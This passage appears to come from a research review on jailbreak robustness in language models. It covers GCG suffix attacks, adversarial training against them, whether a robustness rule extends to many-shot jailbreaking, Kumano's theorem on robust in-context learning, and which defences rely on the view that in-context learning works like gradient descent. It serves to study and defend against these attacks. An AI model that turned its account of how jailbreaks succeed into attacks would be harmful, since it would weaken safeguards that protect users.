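They then tested five open language models against GCG, where $M$ is the number of tokens in the string that the attacker adds. Success rates rose with the ratio in the formula, as predicted. Training on 20-token strings reduced the success rate of strings up to 120 tokens long by at least 30% in every experiment. A theorem about linear regression gave useful guidance for real models, which is rare in this literature.

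The rule may not extend to harmful demonstrations, however. The theorem's attacker makes small changes to inputs whose answers were correct, while a many-shot attacker writes whole exchanges. Anil and colleagues' training on up to ten demonstrations also didn't flatten the curve. If the rule applied to demonstrations with a constant near one, that training should have been plenty for attacks with 30, since the square root of 30 is about 5.5. The theorem bounds an error and doesn't predict a slope, so this result is a reason for caution but doesn't refute the rule.

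More recent theory covers a different threat, in which the demonstrations are clean and the attacker slightly alters the query. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studies the task of separating two clouds of points when the attacker's change is smaller than the distance from the origin to the centre of either cloud. Kumano proves that a deep enough linear transformer, trained on altered queries from many such tasks, approaches the lowest possible error under attack on a new task as its training data and demonstrations increase. A transformer with ordinary training can't do this, even with unlimited data. However, the robust model needs more demonstrations and is in some cases less accurate on unaltered queries.

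Kumano's theorem supports the idea that a model can learn robustness once and apply it to new tasks through its prompt. It does not directly apply to many-shot jailbreaking, where the query is an ordinary harmful question and the demonstrations are the attack.

### Which defences need the gradient-descent view?

Most of these defences can be justified without the gradient-descent view. Input cleaning relies on models treating their own turns differently from a user's text. Fine-tuning on attacks is the standard remedy for almost any attack on a neural network. Warnings and reminders depend on the model following instructions. In-Context Defense has its own theory, about mixtures of safe and harmful text, and Safety Context Retrieval came from the observation that fixed examples generalise poorly to new attacks.

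Anwar and colleagues' theorem depends on the gradient-descent view because it exploits the exact form of one gradient step, but it produces an attack, not a defence. Fu and colleagues' rule comes from the same kind of layer, although their tests on language models would support it whatever algorithm those models use. SafeEnd is the only defence here whose designers derived it from the idea that harmful prompts act like fine-tuning, but someone who knew only that models attend closely to recent text could have designed it too.

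A defence that depended on the gradient-descent view would use it to choose between examples. A researcher could take a hundred refusals, compute how much one actual gradient step on each would raise the probability of refusing a set of harmful queries, and then place each refusal in the prompt of an attacked model. If the refusals whose gradient steps raised that probability most also gave the best protection, beyond what a simple measure of similarity to the query would predict, the view would add something that the other explanations don't. None of these studies made that comparison.
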